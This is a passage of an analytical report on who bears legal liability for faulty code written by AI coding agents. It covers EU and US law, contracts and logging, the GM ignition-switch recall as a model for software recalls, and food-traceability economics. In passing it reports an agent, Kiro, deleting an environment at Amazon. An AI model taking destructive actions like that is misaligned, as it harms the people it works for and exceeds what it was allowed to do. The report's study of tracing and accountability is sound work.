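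The injured person would still have to prove that the agent was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A single flaw is weak evidence, because every model sometimes writes insecure code and companies sell coding agents on the understanding that people will review the results. A high rate of dangerous errors in a common task would be much stronger evidence, especially if competing models rarely made them. The injured person would also have to link the agent's defect to the injury, perhaps with a replay in which the agent produced the flaw more than twice as often as comparable models.

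The model developer might object that this argument in effect reintroduces liability for information. The objection has some merit for a chatbot that only displays code, but it is weaker for an agent that edits files and runs commands. It would not apply to an action such as Kiro's reported deletion of an environment at Amazon.

If the tool vendor and the model developer are different companies, the vendor would be the agent's manufacturer and the model would be one of its components. The model developer could then try to blame the vendor's standing instructions, and both companies would want a record of the harness version.

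### Is a model version a production series?

Under recital 30, a court can find a product defective without proof that it has the defect, if it belongs to the same production series as a product already proven defective. The Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2015, in a case about pacemakers and defibrillators. Without this rule, a patient might have to wait for an implanted device to fail, or have it removed, to show that it was defective.

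There is a good case for treating a model version as a series, because every copy has the same weights and the copies are therefore more alike than any two pacemakers. If a court found that one version makes dangerous errors in dose calculations unusually often, the next injured person could ask the court to accept that the version is defective, without paying for thousands of new runs. This would be particularly useful if the developer had since withdrawn the version.

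The argument fails if the series is the code the model version wrote. Suppose the version leaves out a safety check in 20 of every 100 dose calculators. If all 100 counted as one series, a court could treat the 80 sound ones as defective too. Unlike pacemakers from one production line, which share a design and parts, each calculator came from a different request and different files.

Even copies of the same model may behave differently, as Anthropic's server faults in 2025 showed. A court might therefore have to define the series by how the model was running, which usually only its developer can establish. The 2015 ruling also relied on the very high level of safety that patients can expect from implants, so judges may not extend it to a programming tool.

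On balance, a court could reasonably treat the copies of a model version as a series, but not the programs that version wrote. The claimant would still need a trace record or similar evidence that the version wrote the faulty code, and would have to prove that the defect caused the injury.

The rule is easier to apply to finished devices. If 40,000 pumps run the same release of a program and a court finds one of them defective because of its code, the other 39,999 obviously belong to the same production series. Their owners would need the release identifier but not the model version.

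### Can a safer successor prove a defect?

Under Article 7, a product is not defective solely because a better one exists or comes later. The improvement that Santos de Moura and colleagues measured from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would therefore not by itself prove that GPT-4o was defective. An injured person would have a stronger argument if they compared GPT-4o with models on sale at the same time.

The rule may give less protection to a developer that keeps selling an old model version. Courts consider what people could expect when the product went on the market or, if the manufacturer kept control of it after that, when that control ended. A model that runs on its developer's servers arguably never leaves the developer's control. If OpenAI still offered GPT-4o in 2028, a court might judge the model by the expectations of 2028.

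### An insulin pump and a web shop

Suppose a company sells an insulin pump and used a coding agent to write the pump's firmware. The firmware mixes up two units, and the pump gives a patient ten times the intended dose. The patient survives but has €500,000 in medical costs and lost income.

The patient sues the pump company. A tenfold overdose in normal use is an obvious malfunction, so the court presumes that the pump was defective. Dangerously low blood sugar is the typical result of too much insulin, so the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury. The patient can therefore win without knowing that the company used AI. The company can try to disprove both presumptions, but showing that a model wrote the code does not help it.

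If the malfunction were less obvious, the patient could still rely on Article 10. When technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the patient only has to show that this is likely. The recitals list machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the patient doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The pump company would also remain fully liable if a hacker had used a flaw in the firmware to cause the overdose.

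Suppose an AI-written update stops a web shop's checkout for six hours and the shop loses €400,000 in sales. The company that owns the shop cannot claim under the Directive, which compensates only natural persons (human beings). A sole trader could not recover the lost sales either, because they are a pure economic loss, meaning a loss of money without injury or damage to property or data.

Several of the failures described earlier would fall outside the Directive too:

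| Failure | Claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| The insulin overdose | Yes |
| An update that destroys a family's only copies of its photos | Yes, for the resulting costs |
| The web shop's lost sales | No, because a company lost money |
| The losses of Moonwell's borrowers | Probably not, because they lost money without damage to property or data |
| Strangers reading the clinic's invoices | No, because this is a privacy breach, which data protection law covers |
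| Loss of a company's production database | No, because the data was for professional use |

JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

National law may fill some of these gaps. According to Michot and Kristensen, French law currently allows companies to bring product liability claims and covers property for professional use. German law offers a separate claim for damage to professional property if the manufacturer was negligent. They consider it unsettled whether either country can keep these rules under the new Directive.

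### What the web shop's contract allows

The web shop's best claim is probably against the company that supplied its coding agent, and their contract will decide most of it. Business software contracts, including those for AI tools, usually contain some version of four terms:

- A warranty disclaimer, under which the supplier provides the service "as is" and doesn't promise correct results.
- An exclusion of certain losses, often including lost profits.
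- A cap on what the supplier must pay, often the customer's fees for the previous 12 months.
- An indemnity, a promise to cover claims that other people bring against the customer. For AI output, this usually covers copyright claims but not bugs or security flaws.

Suppose the shop paid €60,000 in fees over the previous year. Even if it proves that the model caused the outage and that the supplier broke the contract, the cap limits its recovery to €60,000, or 15% of its loss. If the contract excludes lost profits, it may get nothing. Spending a few thousand euros on replays could make sense if the shop can recover €60,000, but not if the contract excludes lost profits.

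Article 15 stops these or any other contract terms from limiting what an injured patient can recover, but it does not protect the pump company. After paying the patient €500,000, the company could seek a share from the model developer under Article 14, but a similar cap might again limit it to €60,000. The cap would not apply if the patient sued the model developer directly and won, so the pump company would much prefer the patient to sue the developer.

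National law determines whether the cap is enforceable between the two companies. The Directive explicitly upholds agreements that protect small software firms from such claims, so it is arguable whether similar agreements can protect large ones. Many countries also refuse to enforce a cap if the supplier acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Evidence that a model developer knew of a dangerous fault and kept quiet could therefore matter far more in court than evidence that its model made a mistake.

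Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms. Reed Smith advises companies to check that their contracts give them access to information they may need to defend against a claim. A pump company would want access to the model version and serving configuration, and a promise that both will be kept on record. People can bring claims for ten years after a product goes on the market, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear, which is far longer than Claude Code keeps transcripts by default.

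### What a court can make a company disclose

Under Article 9, the patient must first present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the pump company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. This evidence could include trace records, transcripts and test results. The court can restrict access to protect trade secrets and require the company to present technical evidence in a form that others can understand.

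Courts may also be able to order companies to disclose internal postmortems. Reed Smith warns that many EU countries don't give legal privilege to communications with a company's own lawyers. Having an in-house lawyer write the postmortem might therefore not protect it from disclosure.

The duty applies only to the parties in the case. If the patient sues only the pump company, the Directive doesn't oblige the model developer to produce its serving records, although national law might. The pump company may also have trouble getting those records if it later seeks a contribution from the model developer, because the Directive leaves such claims to national law.

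Article 9 probably doesn't oblige anyone to rerun a model either. The recitals extend disclosure to documents that a company has to create by compiling evidence it already has. Covington reports that Denmark's draft explicitly allows courts to order such documents, while Finland's lets them order only how existing evidence is presented. Rerunning the model produces new evidence, so the patient would probably need a court-appointed expert or the model developer's cooperation.

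### Who benefits from the logs?

The same log can help one company and harm another:

| What the record shows | Who it helps | Who it harms |
|---|---|---|
| The software team gave the model a wrong instruction | Model developer | Software team |
| A test failed and the team released the code anyway | Model developer | Software team |
| The request reached a misconfigured server | Software team | Model developer |
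| The model developer's own tests had found a high flaw rate | Injured person and software team | Model developer |

If the pump company refuses to disclose its evidence, the court presumes that the pump was defective. The outcome is less clear if the company no longer has the evidence. Michot and Kristensen point out that the Directive does not define a failure to disclose, so national laws and courts will have to. A transcript that disappeared after 30 days, long before anyone was hurt, is no longer at the company's disposal, and a court might accept that as a reason for not producing it. Deletion after the patient complained would be much harder to excuse.

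The Directive contains no general duty to keep records. If EU or national law requires a product to log its operation and the product can't, the court presumes it is defective. But the AI Act's logging rules do not cover the session in which a coding agent wrote the firmware.

Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, US courts require it to preserve evidence, which includes suspending routine deletion of relevant records. If it intentionally destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to the company. A duty like this would save whatever still existed when the patient complained, but not a transcript from three years earlier that had already been deleted. For medical devices and other dangerous products, there is therefore a case for requiring companies to keep key records from the start.

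The pump company has good reason to keep its logs even without such a duty. It is liable to the patient whether or not it was careless, so it gains little by deleting evidence that it skipped a review, and the transcript may be its only way to recover part of the damages from the model developer. Under negligence law, evidence of the skipped review could lose the company the case. European manufacturers therefore probably have more to gain from keeping logs than American ones.

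Logs can also affect how long a model developer remains open to a lawsuit. The patient has three years to sue, but the period starts only when they know, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the company that can be held liable. If the patient first learns of the model developer's role from a trace record four years after the accident, they might be too late to sue the pump company but still able to sue the model developer, within the ten-year limit.

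### How US law differs

In the United States, these claims fall mostly under state law. A patient suing for negligence would have to show that the model developer failed to take reasonable care and owed a duty to someone it had never dealt with. Many states also allow product liability claims without proof of carelessness, but courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. To prove that a design is defective, the patient often has to show that a safer alternative was feasible. A competing model with a much lower flaw rate could be useful evidence.

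The web shop would do little better than in Europe. Under the economic loss rule, which most states apply in some form, a business generally can't use negligence or product liability law to recover purely financial losses from a faulty product. Courts leave such losses to the contract, because the two companies could have agreed who would bear the risk. This reasoning is stronger for a large bank than for a small shop that had to accept the supplier's standard terms.

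Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that state law was flexible enough to deal with AI, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Ohm still urged Congress to make AI developers liable without fault, which would move US law closer to the EU's.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

The most publicised Senate proposal would do little for people harmed by faulty code. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill on criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents. Hawley said before the hearing that the plan would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would cover an agent that broke into a hospital's systems, but probably not one that accidentally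 left a flaw in the hospital's software.

The AI LEAD Act, an older bill that Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, is more relevant. It would allow product liability claims against the developers of AI systems. The Senate Judiciary Committee's text of the *AI LEAD Act* has a section on harm to businesses as well as consumers, and another on unconscionable limits on liability. Depending on how courts read those sections, the web shop might be able to recover lost sales that the EU Directive excludes, despite the cap in its contract.

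In the House, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. That could help someone like the patient, who has no contract with the model developer.

Senate negotiators have also discussed a duty of care, which would require AI developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers had taken those steps. Stan (2026) adds in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would override state AI laws. If the final wording also blocked ordinary state-law claims, injured people could have fewer rights than before.

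None of these had become law by early November, when Democrats, who had just won both chambers of Congress, were preparing further bills on testing and liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). At the September hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, made the most useful suggestion for tracing, which was that companies preserve agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. That record could show whether a model had noticed a problem and carried on, although written reasoning does not always reliably explain why a model acted.

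The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025, but the European Parliament is still arguing about them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members called for new rules in an October debate. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted them to cover the testing and development of AI as well.

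Van Sparrentak's proposal would address a gap in the Product Liability Directive. A manufacturer has a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. A model developer could try to use this defence if an unreleased agent damaged someone's property during a test.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. The Act lets regulators demand information from model developers and fine them. But a fine doesn't compensate the web shop or help the pump company recover what it paid the patient.

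## The General Motors ignition switch: what a recall needs from part numbers

A recall is meant to reach defective products before they hurt anyone else. In 2014 General Motors recalled about 2.19 million cars in the United States because their ignition switches could slip out of position and disable the airbags. The recall came years late, partly because an engineer had approved a redesigned switch in 2006 without changing its part number. Recalling the work of a faulty model version would similarly depend on records of which code it wrote, and few software teams have them. Even with good records, the recall would mostly mean inspecting code, because much of what the version wrote would be sound.

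### A new switch under the old number

An ignition switch has to hold the key in the "run" position while the car is moving. In the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other small GM cars, the switch turned too easily, so a heavy key ring or a jolt could move the key to "accessory" or "off". The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the front airbags might not inflate in a crash.

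The supplier, Delphi, tested the switch in January 2002, and every set of samples fell below GM's specification (Taylor and Ziegler, 2014, *How one rogue employee can upend a whole company*). Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer responsible for the switch, approved it anyway. Drivers soon reported stalls, but GM's engineers did not consider them a safety problem because they didn't realise the airbags could fail too. In December 2005, GM told dealers to advise customers to take unnecessary items off their key rings.

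On 26 April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger spring and plunger for the switch, and Delphi began fitting them later that year. Automotive News Europe's *Blame for 'switch from hell' falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014) reports that keeping the old part number broke GM's own rules.

GM later hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. Valukas (2014), in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, told a Senate committee that the unchanged part number led to "years of confusion among investigators". Accidents were much less common in cars from the 2008 model year onwards, yet the switch appeared to be the same.

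In a letter to the US car safety regulator, General Motors (2014) described how its staff looked for another explanation. In 2012 an engineer tested switches from a salvage yard and found that some from older cars turned too easily. GM's records showed no design change to explain this. The investigators considered a new anti-theft system in the 2008 Cobalt, then ran two studies, which were inconclusive. In 2009 a safety engineer had asked DeGiorgio directly, and he had said that no relevant change had been made. He later said he did not remember approving one.

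In 2013 an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took old and new switches apart and found that they differed. That October, Delphi gave GM its records of the change. DeGiorgio's signed approval also survived, but it referred only to GM's internal code for the Ion, so anyone searching for changes to the Cobalt could easily have missed it.

A new part number would probably have shortened the search for the cause, but the delay had other causes too. The House Energy and Commerce Committee concluded in *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* that the regulator could have spotted the defect by 2007, when it had a state trooper's report linking the switch to the airbags. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York stated in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* that GM knew by spring 2012 that the switch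 could disable airbags, and took about 20 months to disclose it.

GM had linked 13 deaths to the switch when it announced the recall, and it had acknowledged 15 by September 2015. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries and paid $594.5 million, according to CNNMoney (2015). The fund rejected another 349 death claims. GM also forfeited $900 million under an agreement that deferred criminal charges, and paid the regulator a $35 million penalty for reporting the defect late.

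### How GM carried out the recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires a carmaker to report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) also bars GM from delaying a recall meeting on the grounds that it has not yet found the precise cause or a remedy.

The carmaker then has to work out which cars are affected. GM reported three groups:

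| Date reported in 2014 | Cars | Number in the US |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Chevrolet Cobalt from 2005–2007 and Pontiac G5 from 2007 | 619,122 |
| 25 February | Saturn Ion, Saturn Sky, Chevrolet HHR and Pontiac Solstice, up to 2007 | 748,024 |
| 28 March | Later cars that might have received an old switch during a repair | 823,788 |

The second group of cars had the same switch as the first, but the proposal given to the committee that ordered the recall covered only the Cobalt and G5. GM's investigators had overlooked fatal crashes in the 2004 Ion, whose crash recorder stored nothing when the engine was off. A search for every car with that switch would have found the second group without needing any crash data.

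Supplier records help to check such a list. Two days after GM reported the second group, NHTSA sent Delphi an email, *Distribution questions* (Timian, 2014), asking whether any other GM cars had the switch and whether Delphi had sold the switch, or the spring and plunger inside it, to other carmakers.

GM added the third group because it could not trace its spare parts. General Motors' *GM Moves to Secure Recalled Ignition Switches* (2014) estimates that dealers and wholesalers had bought about 95,000 faulty switches. About 90,000 of these had gone into older cars, and the other 5,000 or so might be in newer cars. GM could not practically find those switches among thousands of retailers, so it recalled every car that might have one. At most, about one in 165 of the recalled cars in this group had a faulty spare.

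GM sources told WardsAuto that uncertainty over other undocumented part changes had led the company to recall millions more older vehicles (*GM Pledges to Fix Safety ‘Failures,’ But Questions Remain*). GM also stopped letting one person order a part change alone.

To find the owners, GM used vehicle identification numbers (VINs), the unique codes on every car. It matched them with names and addresses from registration records, and dealers could look up a VIN to see whether a car was being recalled. Other products have similar codes. A lot number on a box of medicine identifies its batch, so a manufacturer can recall one batch and leave the rest on sale. A unique device identifier on a pacemaker or insulin pump gives the maker and model, usually with a lot or serial number, so a hospital can check which patients have an affected device.

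GM wrote to owners before it had enough new switches and told them to remove everything except the car key from the key ring until the repair. General Motors' *Ignition Switch Replacement* (2014) instructed dealers to replace every switch in the third group, including any that a garage had already changed.

Carmakers report their recall progress to NHTSA every quarter. By mid-2014 General Motors (GM) had repaired 281,581 cars, about 13%, and 139,592 notices to owners could not be delivered. GM's *Recall Quarterly Report 14V-171* (2016), on a separate key fault in almost the same cars, gives a completion rate of 56% in January 2015 and 69% a year later. By 2018 GM had fixed 96% of the cars with the faulty switch, compared with about 75% in most US recalls, according to GM Authority's *GM Says 96 Percent Of Vehicles Recalled For Ignition Switch Have Been* (2018). GM was still looking for 170,000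 vehicles.

### Who could find a model version's code?

Suppose a model developer learns that one of its model versions makes a dangerous mistake unusually often. Repeated tests can confirm the defect. The version's name and the dates it was on sale give a first limit on which code could be affected. However, a fault in the developer's servers can change a model's behaviour without changing its name, much as GM's switch changed without a new part number.

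The next step is a forward search for running systems that contain code from this version. Nobody has all the information this requires. The model developer's billing records probably show which customers used the version, but if they used it through another company's coding agent, only that company may know who they were. The software team has the code and can search it for trace records or signatures, but if the team sells its program to others, it may not know which customers have installed which release. Software also has no equivalent of the registration records that connected GM's VINs to people's addresses.

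A software team could prepare for this search with an inventory made up of three short lists:

| List | What each entry contains | Where the team can get it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written code | Commit, files and lines, dated model version, and a serving identifier if one exists | Trace records |
| Releases | Release identifier and the commit the team built it from | The program that builds releases |
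| Installations | Customer or server, current release, date and a contact | Support records or automatic update checks |

The commit links the first list to the second, and the release identifier links the second to the third. Git can list the labelled releases that contain a given commit, so the team would not have to record that separately. After a squash merge or rebase, though, the team would have to add the new commit identifier to the first list, or the search would fail.

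Few teams could fill in the first list for their existing code, because so few commits have a record of the model version.

### An invented recall

A company sells document-management software to 400 law firms, which run it on their own servers. For six months, its programmers' tools included an AI model version dated 10 March 2026. The model developer then announces that this version often writes code that doesn't check the type of file a user uploads, so an attacker might be able to upload a program and run it on the server. In the developer's tests, the version omitted the check 10% of the time, compared with 1% for other models.

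The company then works through the recall:

1. Its list of AI-written code shows that the version contributed to 1,800 of the 9,000 commits from those six months.
2. Of these, 60 handle uploads. Reviewers test all 60 and find six without the check.
3. Git shows that the faulty commits are in releases 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3. The reviewers confirm that nobody has since rewritten the faulty lines.
4. The list of installations shows that 250 of the 400 law firms run one of those releases. The company fixes the code in release 5.4 and writes to them.
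5. A month later, 200 firms have installed the new release, a completion rate of 80%. The company phones the other 50.

Without the model version, the reviewers would have had to test all 150 commits that handled uploads in those months. If the remaining 90 had an error rate of 1%, they would contain about one more fault. In that case, knowing the version let the company find about six of the seven faults by testing 40% of the commits.

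The benefit of knowing the model version depends on how hard the fault is to recognise. If a scanner could reliably detect the missing check, the company could scan all 150 commits in minutes and would have little need to know the version. Knowing it matters more when a person has to read the code and work out what it should have done.

The list of installations would be useful whoever wrote the faulty code, so it is probably the best place for a team to start. Without it, the company would have to write to all 400 firms and could not tell how many had installed the repair.

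### Where the comparison with car parts fails

The original switches in the recalled cars shared one weak design, whereas a model version writes different code for each request. In the invented recall, 54 of the 60 upload commits were sound. (For the same reason, a court might treat the copies of a model version as one production series, but hardly the programs it wrote.)

A recall can be reasonable even when few of the recalled parts are faulty. GM was prepared to replace about 165 switches to remove one bad spare, because a faulty switch could kill someone and the replacement was a standard part that took a dealer about 90 minutes to fit, including new keys. Code has no standard replacement, so if the company had asked another model to rewrite all 60 commits, the new code would have needed its own review and might have had different faults. Inspecting the code and repairing only the six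 faults is safer.

Withdrawing a model version also leaves the code it has already written in place, just as Delphi's stronger switch of 2006 did not fix cars already on the road. Withdrawal stops the version from writing more faulty code, which may be reason enough to do it, but the developer should keep the version available for replays.

Code is also easier to lose track of than a spare part. Each of GM's missing switches was at least sold, but a programmer can copy a function into another project without leaving a record of where it came from, and later edits make the copy harder to match with the original. Another model may also use the faulty function as an example, as the models in Yu and colleagues' tests did with code they were shown, and repeat the mistake in code that the recalled version never wrote. A recall based on trace records would miss all of these copies.

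Software can be much faster to repair than cars. If a company runs its program on its own servers, a single update can fix it for every customer within minutes. Programs on customers' machines take longer, and a medical device that never connects to the internet might be as hard to reach as an old Cobalt.

### What a recall could reasonably demand

The model developer would first have to notify every customer it knew had used the version, and ask tool vendors to pass the notice on. A useful notice would have to give the exact version and dates, the kind of task, the error rate and an example of the mistake, and ideally include a scanner rule or test for it. The developer shouldn't wait to send it until it understands why the model makes the mistake, for the same reason that NHTSA no longer lets GM delay a recall meeting until GM knows the precise cause.

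Software teams would scan their code for the mistake, including code with no known author, since many of the version's commits would be unsigned. People would then review the version's work where a missed fault could do the most harm, such as in logins, payments and medicine dosing. If teams reported how many pieces of code they had checked and how many were faulty, the developer would learn the error rate in real projects and could correct its notice.

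A notice describing a common security mistake could help attackers find vulnerable programs, whereas publicising the ignition defect gave nobody a way to attack a Cobalt. The developer could warn customers privately first, but a secret shared with thousands of companies would soon leak, and attackers can also discover the mistake themselves by testing the model. On balance, the developer should publish once a scanner or test is ready, because defenders can then check their own code at least as quickly as attackers can.

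Too many notices would also be a problem. If nearly every model makes the same mistake, as with the log entries in Santos de Moura and colleagues' tests, a notice for each version wouldn't help teams decide which code to check first. Recalls make more sense for serious mistakes that one version makes several times as often as comparable versions do. For mistakes that all models make, teams need better tests.

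### Do existing software records name the model?

Three existing practices cover parts of a recall, but none of them routinely records which model wrote the code.

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. If someone finds a flaw in version 2.3 of a shared library, a software team can search its lists for every product that contains that version. The US government's 2021 list of minimum contents includes each component's name, version and supplier, and how the components depend on one another, but not the model that wrote them. A list of components is also too coarse to trace code to a model. When a coding agent adds 50 lines to a company's own program, the program is still listed as one component made by that company. Some newer formats can list AI models, but mainly those that are part of the finished product. A team could add the generating model as a note,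 though other companies' software might not be able to read it.

CVE notices identify the affected product and releases, and often the type of weakness, so users can check whether they need an update. The standard record has no field for the model that wrote the flawed code, so Georgia Tech's researchers have to work backwards from each fix and look for signatures left by AI tools.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products with digital elements, adds a duty to report. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe security incidents, through a single online platform. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, confirmed that the platform was running by 14 September. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities*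 (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets three deadlines:

- An early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem.
- A fuller notification, with an initial assessment, within 72 hours.
- A final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour notification for an incident.

Brombach (2026), in *CRA Reporting*, describes the result as a public report, but according to ENISA's factsheet, the reports go to the agency and to national cybersecurity response teams, with measures to keep them confidential. The Act separately requires manufacturers to inform affected users.

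The Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour deadline is much shorter than the five working days GM had, but the duty to report starts later. GM had to report once it had identified a safety defect, whether or not anyone had been hurt. Under the Act, a manufacturer that finds a dangerous vulnerability in its product does not have to report it to the authorities until there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, unless there has also been a severe incident. A model developer that finds a high error rate in its own tests would normally have nothing to report about its customers' products. Online services that are not part of a product, such as many websites, are mostly outside the Act.

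The rest of the Act applies from December 2027, when manufacturers will also have to draw up a software bill of materials covering at least a product's main components. The Act does not require this list or the reports to name the model that wrote the code. The final report on a severe incident must give the likely type of threat or root cause, so a manufacturer could name the model there if it had kept the records and thought the model relevant.

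An optional field for the model version in the final report would be an easy improvement. ENISA receives reports about products from many companies, so it could notice the same version behind similar flaws long before any one manufacturer did. At first most manufacturers would probably have to enter "unknown", and a cluster of reports might only reflect how widely people used a version. But a cluster would give ENISA a reason to ask the model developer for tests, and the developer could compare the version's error rate with those of other models.

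## Food traceability: would attribution lead to safer models?

Recalls and lawsuits deal with faulty code after a model has written it. Attribution might also prevent some faulty code, if model developers expect people to trace expensive failures back to them. Economists have studied whether tracing has this effect in food, where an illness may come from any of hundreds of farms. Their evidence suggests that tracing makes suppliers more careful, mainly when a buyer or regulator acts on the results and the fault is cheap to fix. Contracts protect model developers from most claims, so pressure from customers will probably do more than lawsuits to make models safer.

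### How tracing gives farms a reason to be careful

*Traceability, Liability, and Incentives for Food Safety and Quality* (Pouliot and Sumner, 2008) models a simple supply chain in which farms sell food to marketers, who sell it to consumers. Either a farm or a marketer can make the food unsafe. A consumer who falls ill can claim compensation only by showing which marketer sold the food, and that marketer can pass the cost back only by showing which farm supplied it.

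A farm therefore pays only if both searches succeed:

chance that the farm pays = chance of tracing the food to the marketer × chance of tracing it on to the farm

Suppose an illness has a 50% chance of being traced to the marketer and, if it is, an 80% chance of then being traced to the farm. The farm pays for 40% of the illnesses it causes. Better records at the marketer could raise the 80% to 100%, but the farm would still pay for only half. One of the model's main predictions is that poor tracing between consumers and marketers weakens the incentives of farms too.

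In the model, food also becomes less safe as the number of farms and marketers grows. Poor tracing lets each farm leave most of the cost of its carelessness to the others. Suppose a marketer mixes vegetables from ten farms, can't tell which one caused an illness, and splits the cost equally among them. One farm could prevent a $1,000 illness by spending $200 on cleaning, but that would save the farm only $100, so it doesn't clean. With four farms, the saving would be $250 and the cleaning would be worthwhile. With perfect tracing, the farm would save the full $1,000 however many others there were.

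Only a handful of companies develop the leading models, so this problem should be milder among them than among farms. But software has a longer chain. A failure may have to be traced from the customer to the software team, then to the tool vendor and then to the model developer, and each step can fail.

### Did tracing make suppliers safer?

The cleanest evidence comes from a randomised trial in Kenya, where dairy cooperatives pour many farmers' milk into shared cans and pay by volume, so a farmer gains by adding water. Xu (2025), in *Farm to Fridge*, recorded how much milk each farmer contributed to each can, tested the cans, and used a statistical model to estimate who was adding water. The model could distinguish between farmers because the mix of farmers in each can changed from day to day. When farmers and their cooperatives received the estimates, the farmers added 21.9% less water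 than a control group. In another group, whose milk Xu tested individually, farmers added 12.6% less, a difference that could have been due to chance.

The penalties were mild. For two rounds, the cooperatives only talked to the farmers with poor results. After the third, they temporarily withheld part of the payment from a few who had ignored the warnings.

US chicken plants responded more strongly to publicity. In March 2008, the Department of Agriculture began naming plants where at least 7 of 51 sampled carcasses had tested positive for Salmonella. Bovay (2020), in *Moral hazard under discrete information disclosure*, estimates that this cut the rate of positive samples by about 55%. Ollinger and Bovay, in *Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information*, report that the average plant's rate stayed at about 12% from 2001 to 2006 and was between 5% and 7% from 2007 to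 2010. Much of the improvement therefore came after the department warned plants in 2006 but before it named any, so the threat of naming may have mattered even more than the naming itself. The department inspects nearly every plant, so neither study had a proper control group, and something else may explain part of the drop. The department had few other ways to pressure plants, because a court had ruled in 2001 that it could not close one for failing Salmonella tests.

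PulseNet, a network of US laboratories, compares the genetic fingerprints of bacteria from patients in different states to find illnesses with a common source. States joined at different times, which let Scharff, Besser and colleagues estimate the network's effect in *A Network for Foodborne Disease Surveillance*. They attribute about 276,000 avoided illnesses a year to better information and greater industry accountability, and about 19,800 to faster recalls. Scharff told Ohio State University that better business practices probably explain most of the avoided illnesses. His explanation is reasonable, but the study counted illnesses and did not observe what companies changed.

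Evidence on PulseNet's newer method, which reads a bacterium's whole genome, is less helpful here. *An economic evaluation of the Whole Genome Sequencing source tracking program* (Brown, Allard and colleagues, 2021) found about six fewer recorded illnesses a year per bacterium for every 1,000 genomes in the database. Without adjustments for the year, the bacterium and the type of food, the same data show about seven more illnesses. The average outbreak also became smaller, but faster detection could cause that even if no supplier took more care.

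Recalls seem to have a similar effect on carmakers. *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, by Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, studied 27 carmakers from 1995 to 2011 and found that larger recalls were followed by fewer injuries and fewer recalls, partly because the cars became more reliable. This is a correlation, but it is what we would expect if an expensive recall makes a company more careful.

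### What would have to be true of model developers

The food studies support the same argument about models only if five things are true:

1. People can attribute failures to the right model version.
2. The results reach someone who can reward or penalise the model developer.
3. The penalty depends on how safe the version is.
4. The developer can reduce the flaw at a reasonable cost.
5. Software teams don't relax their own checks.

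Attribution can be useful even when it is imperfect. In the World Bank's *Let the cream rise to the top*, Xu reports a correlation of 0.75 between the estimates of added water and tests of individual farmers' milk, where 1 would be a perfect match. The estimates were accurate enough to change what farmers did. Similarly, people could compare model versions across thousands of cases even if some attributions were wrong.

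Wrong attributions can hide the difference between a careful developer and a careless one. Suppose one developer's model causes 100 failures a year and another's causes 20, and investigators trace half of each, for counts of 50 and 10. If investigators also wrongly blame each developer for 30 failures, the counts become 80 and 40, and a model that is five times as safe looks only twice as safe. For unsigned code, wrong attributions could easily outnumber correct ones, so accurate attribution depends on trace records.

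Getting the results to the right people is harder. Van Campenhout, Ariong and colleagues (2026, *When Quality (Doesn’t) Pay*) gave milk-testing equipment to collection centres in randomly chosen parts of Uganda. A year later, added water was down by almost a third, probably because the centres could now enforce their minimum standard. But no buyer had started paying more for better milk, so farmers had no reason to exceed that standard.

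In a follow-up experiment, the researchers paid bonuses for rich milk to the traders who carry it from farms to the centres. When the standard was hard to meet, the traders found richer milk but kept the money, and the price they paid farmers fell by about 1.9%. The farmers hadn't been told about the bonuses and couldn't demand a share.

A vendor like Cursor sits similarly between software teams and model developers. If a team complains about insecure code, the vendor might add a standing instruction to its harness or offer a refund, and the model developer might never hear of it. But a vendor that buys for many thousands of programmers can threaten to take its business elsewhere, which no small team can do. Attribution will influence model developers through vendors only if vendors use it to choose models.

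### Penalties that miss their target

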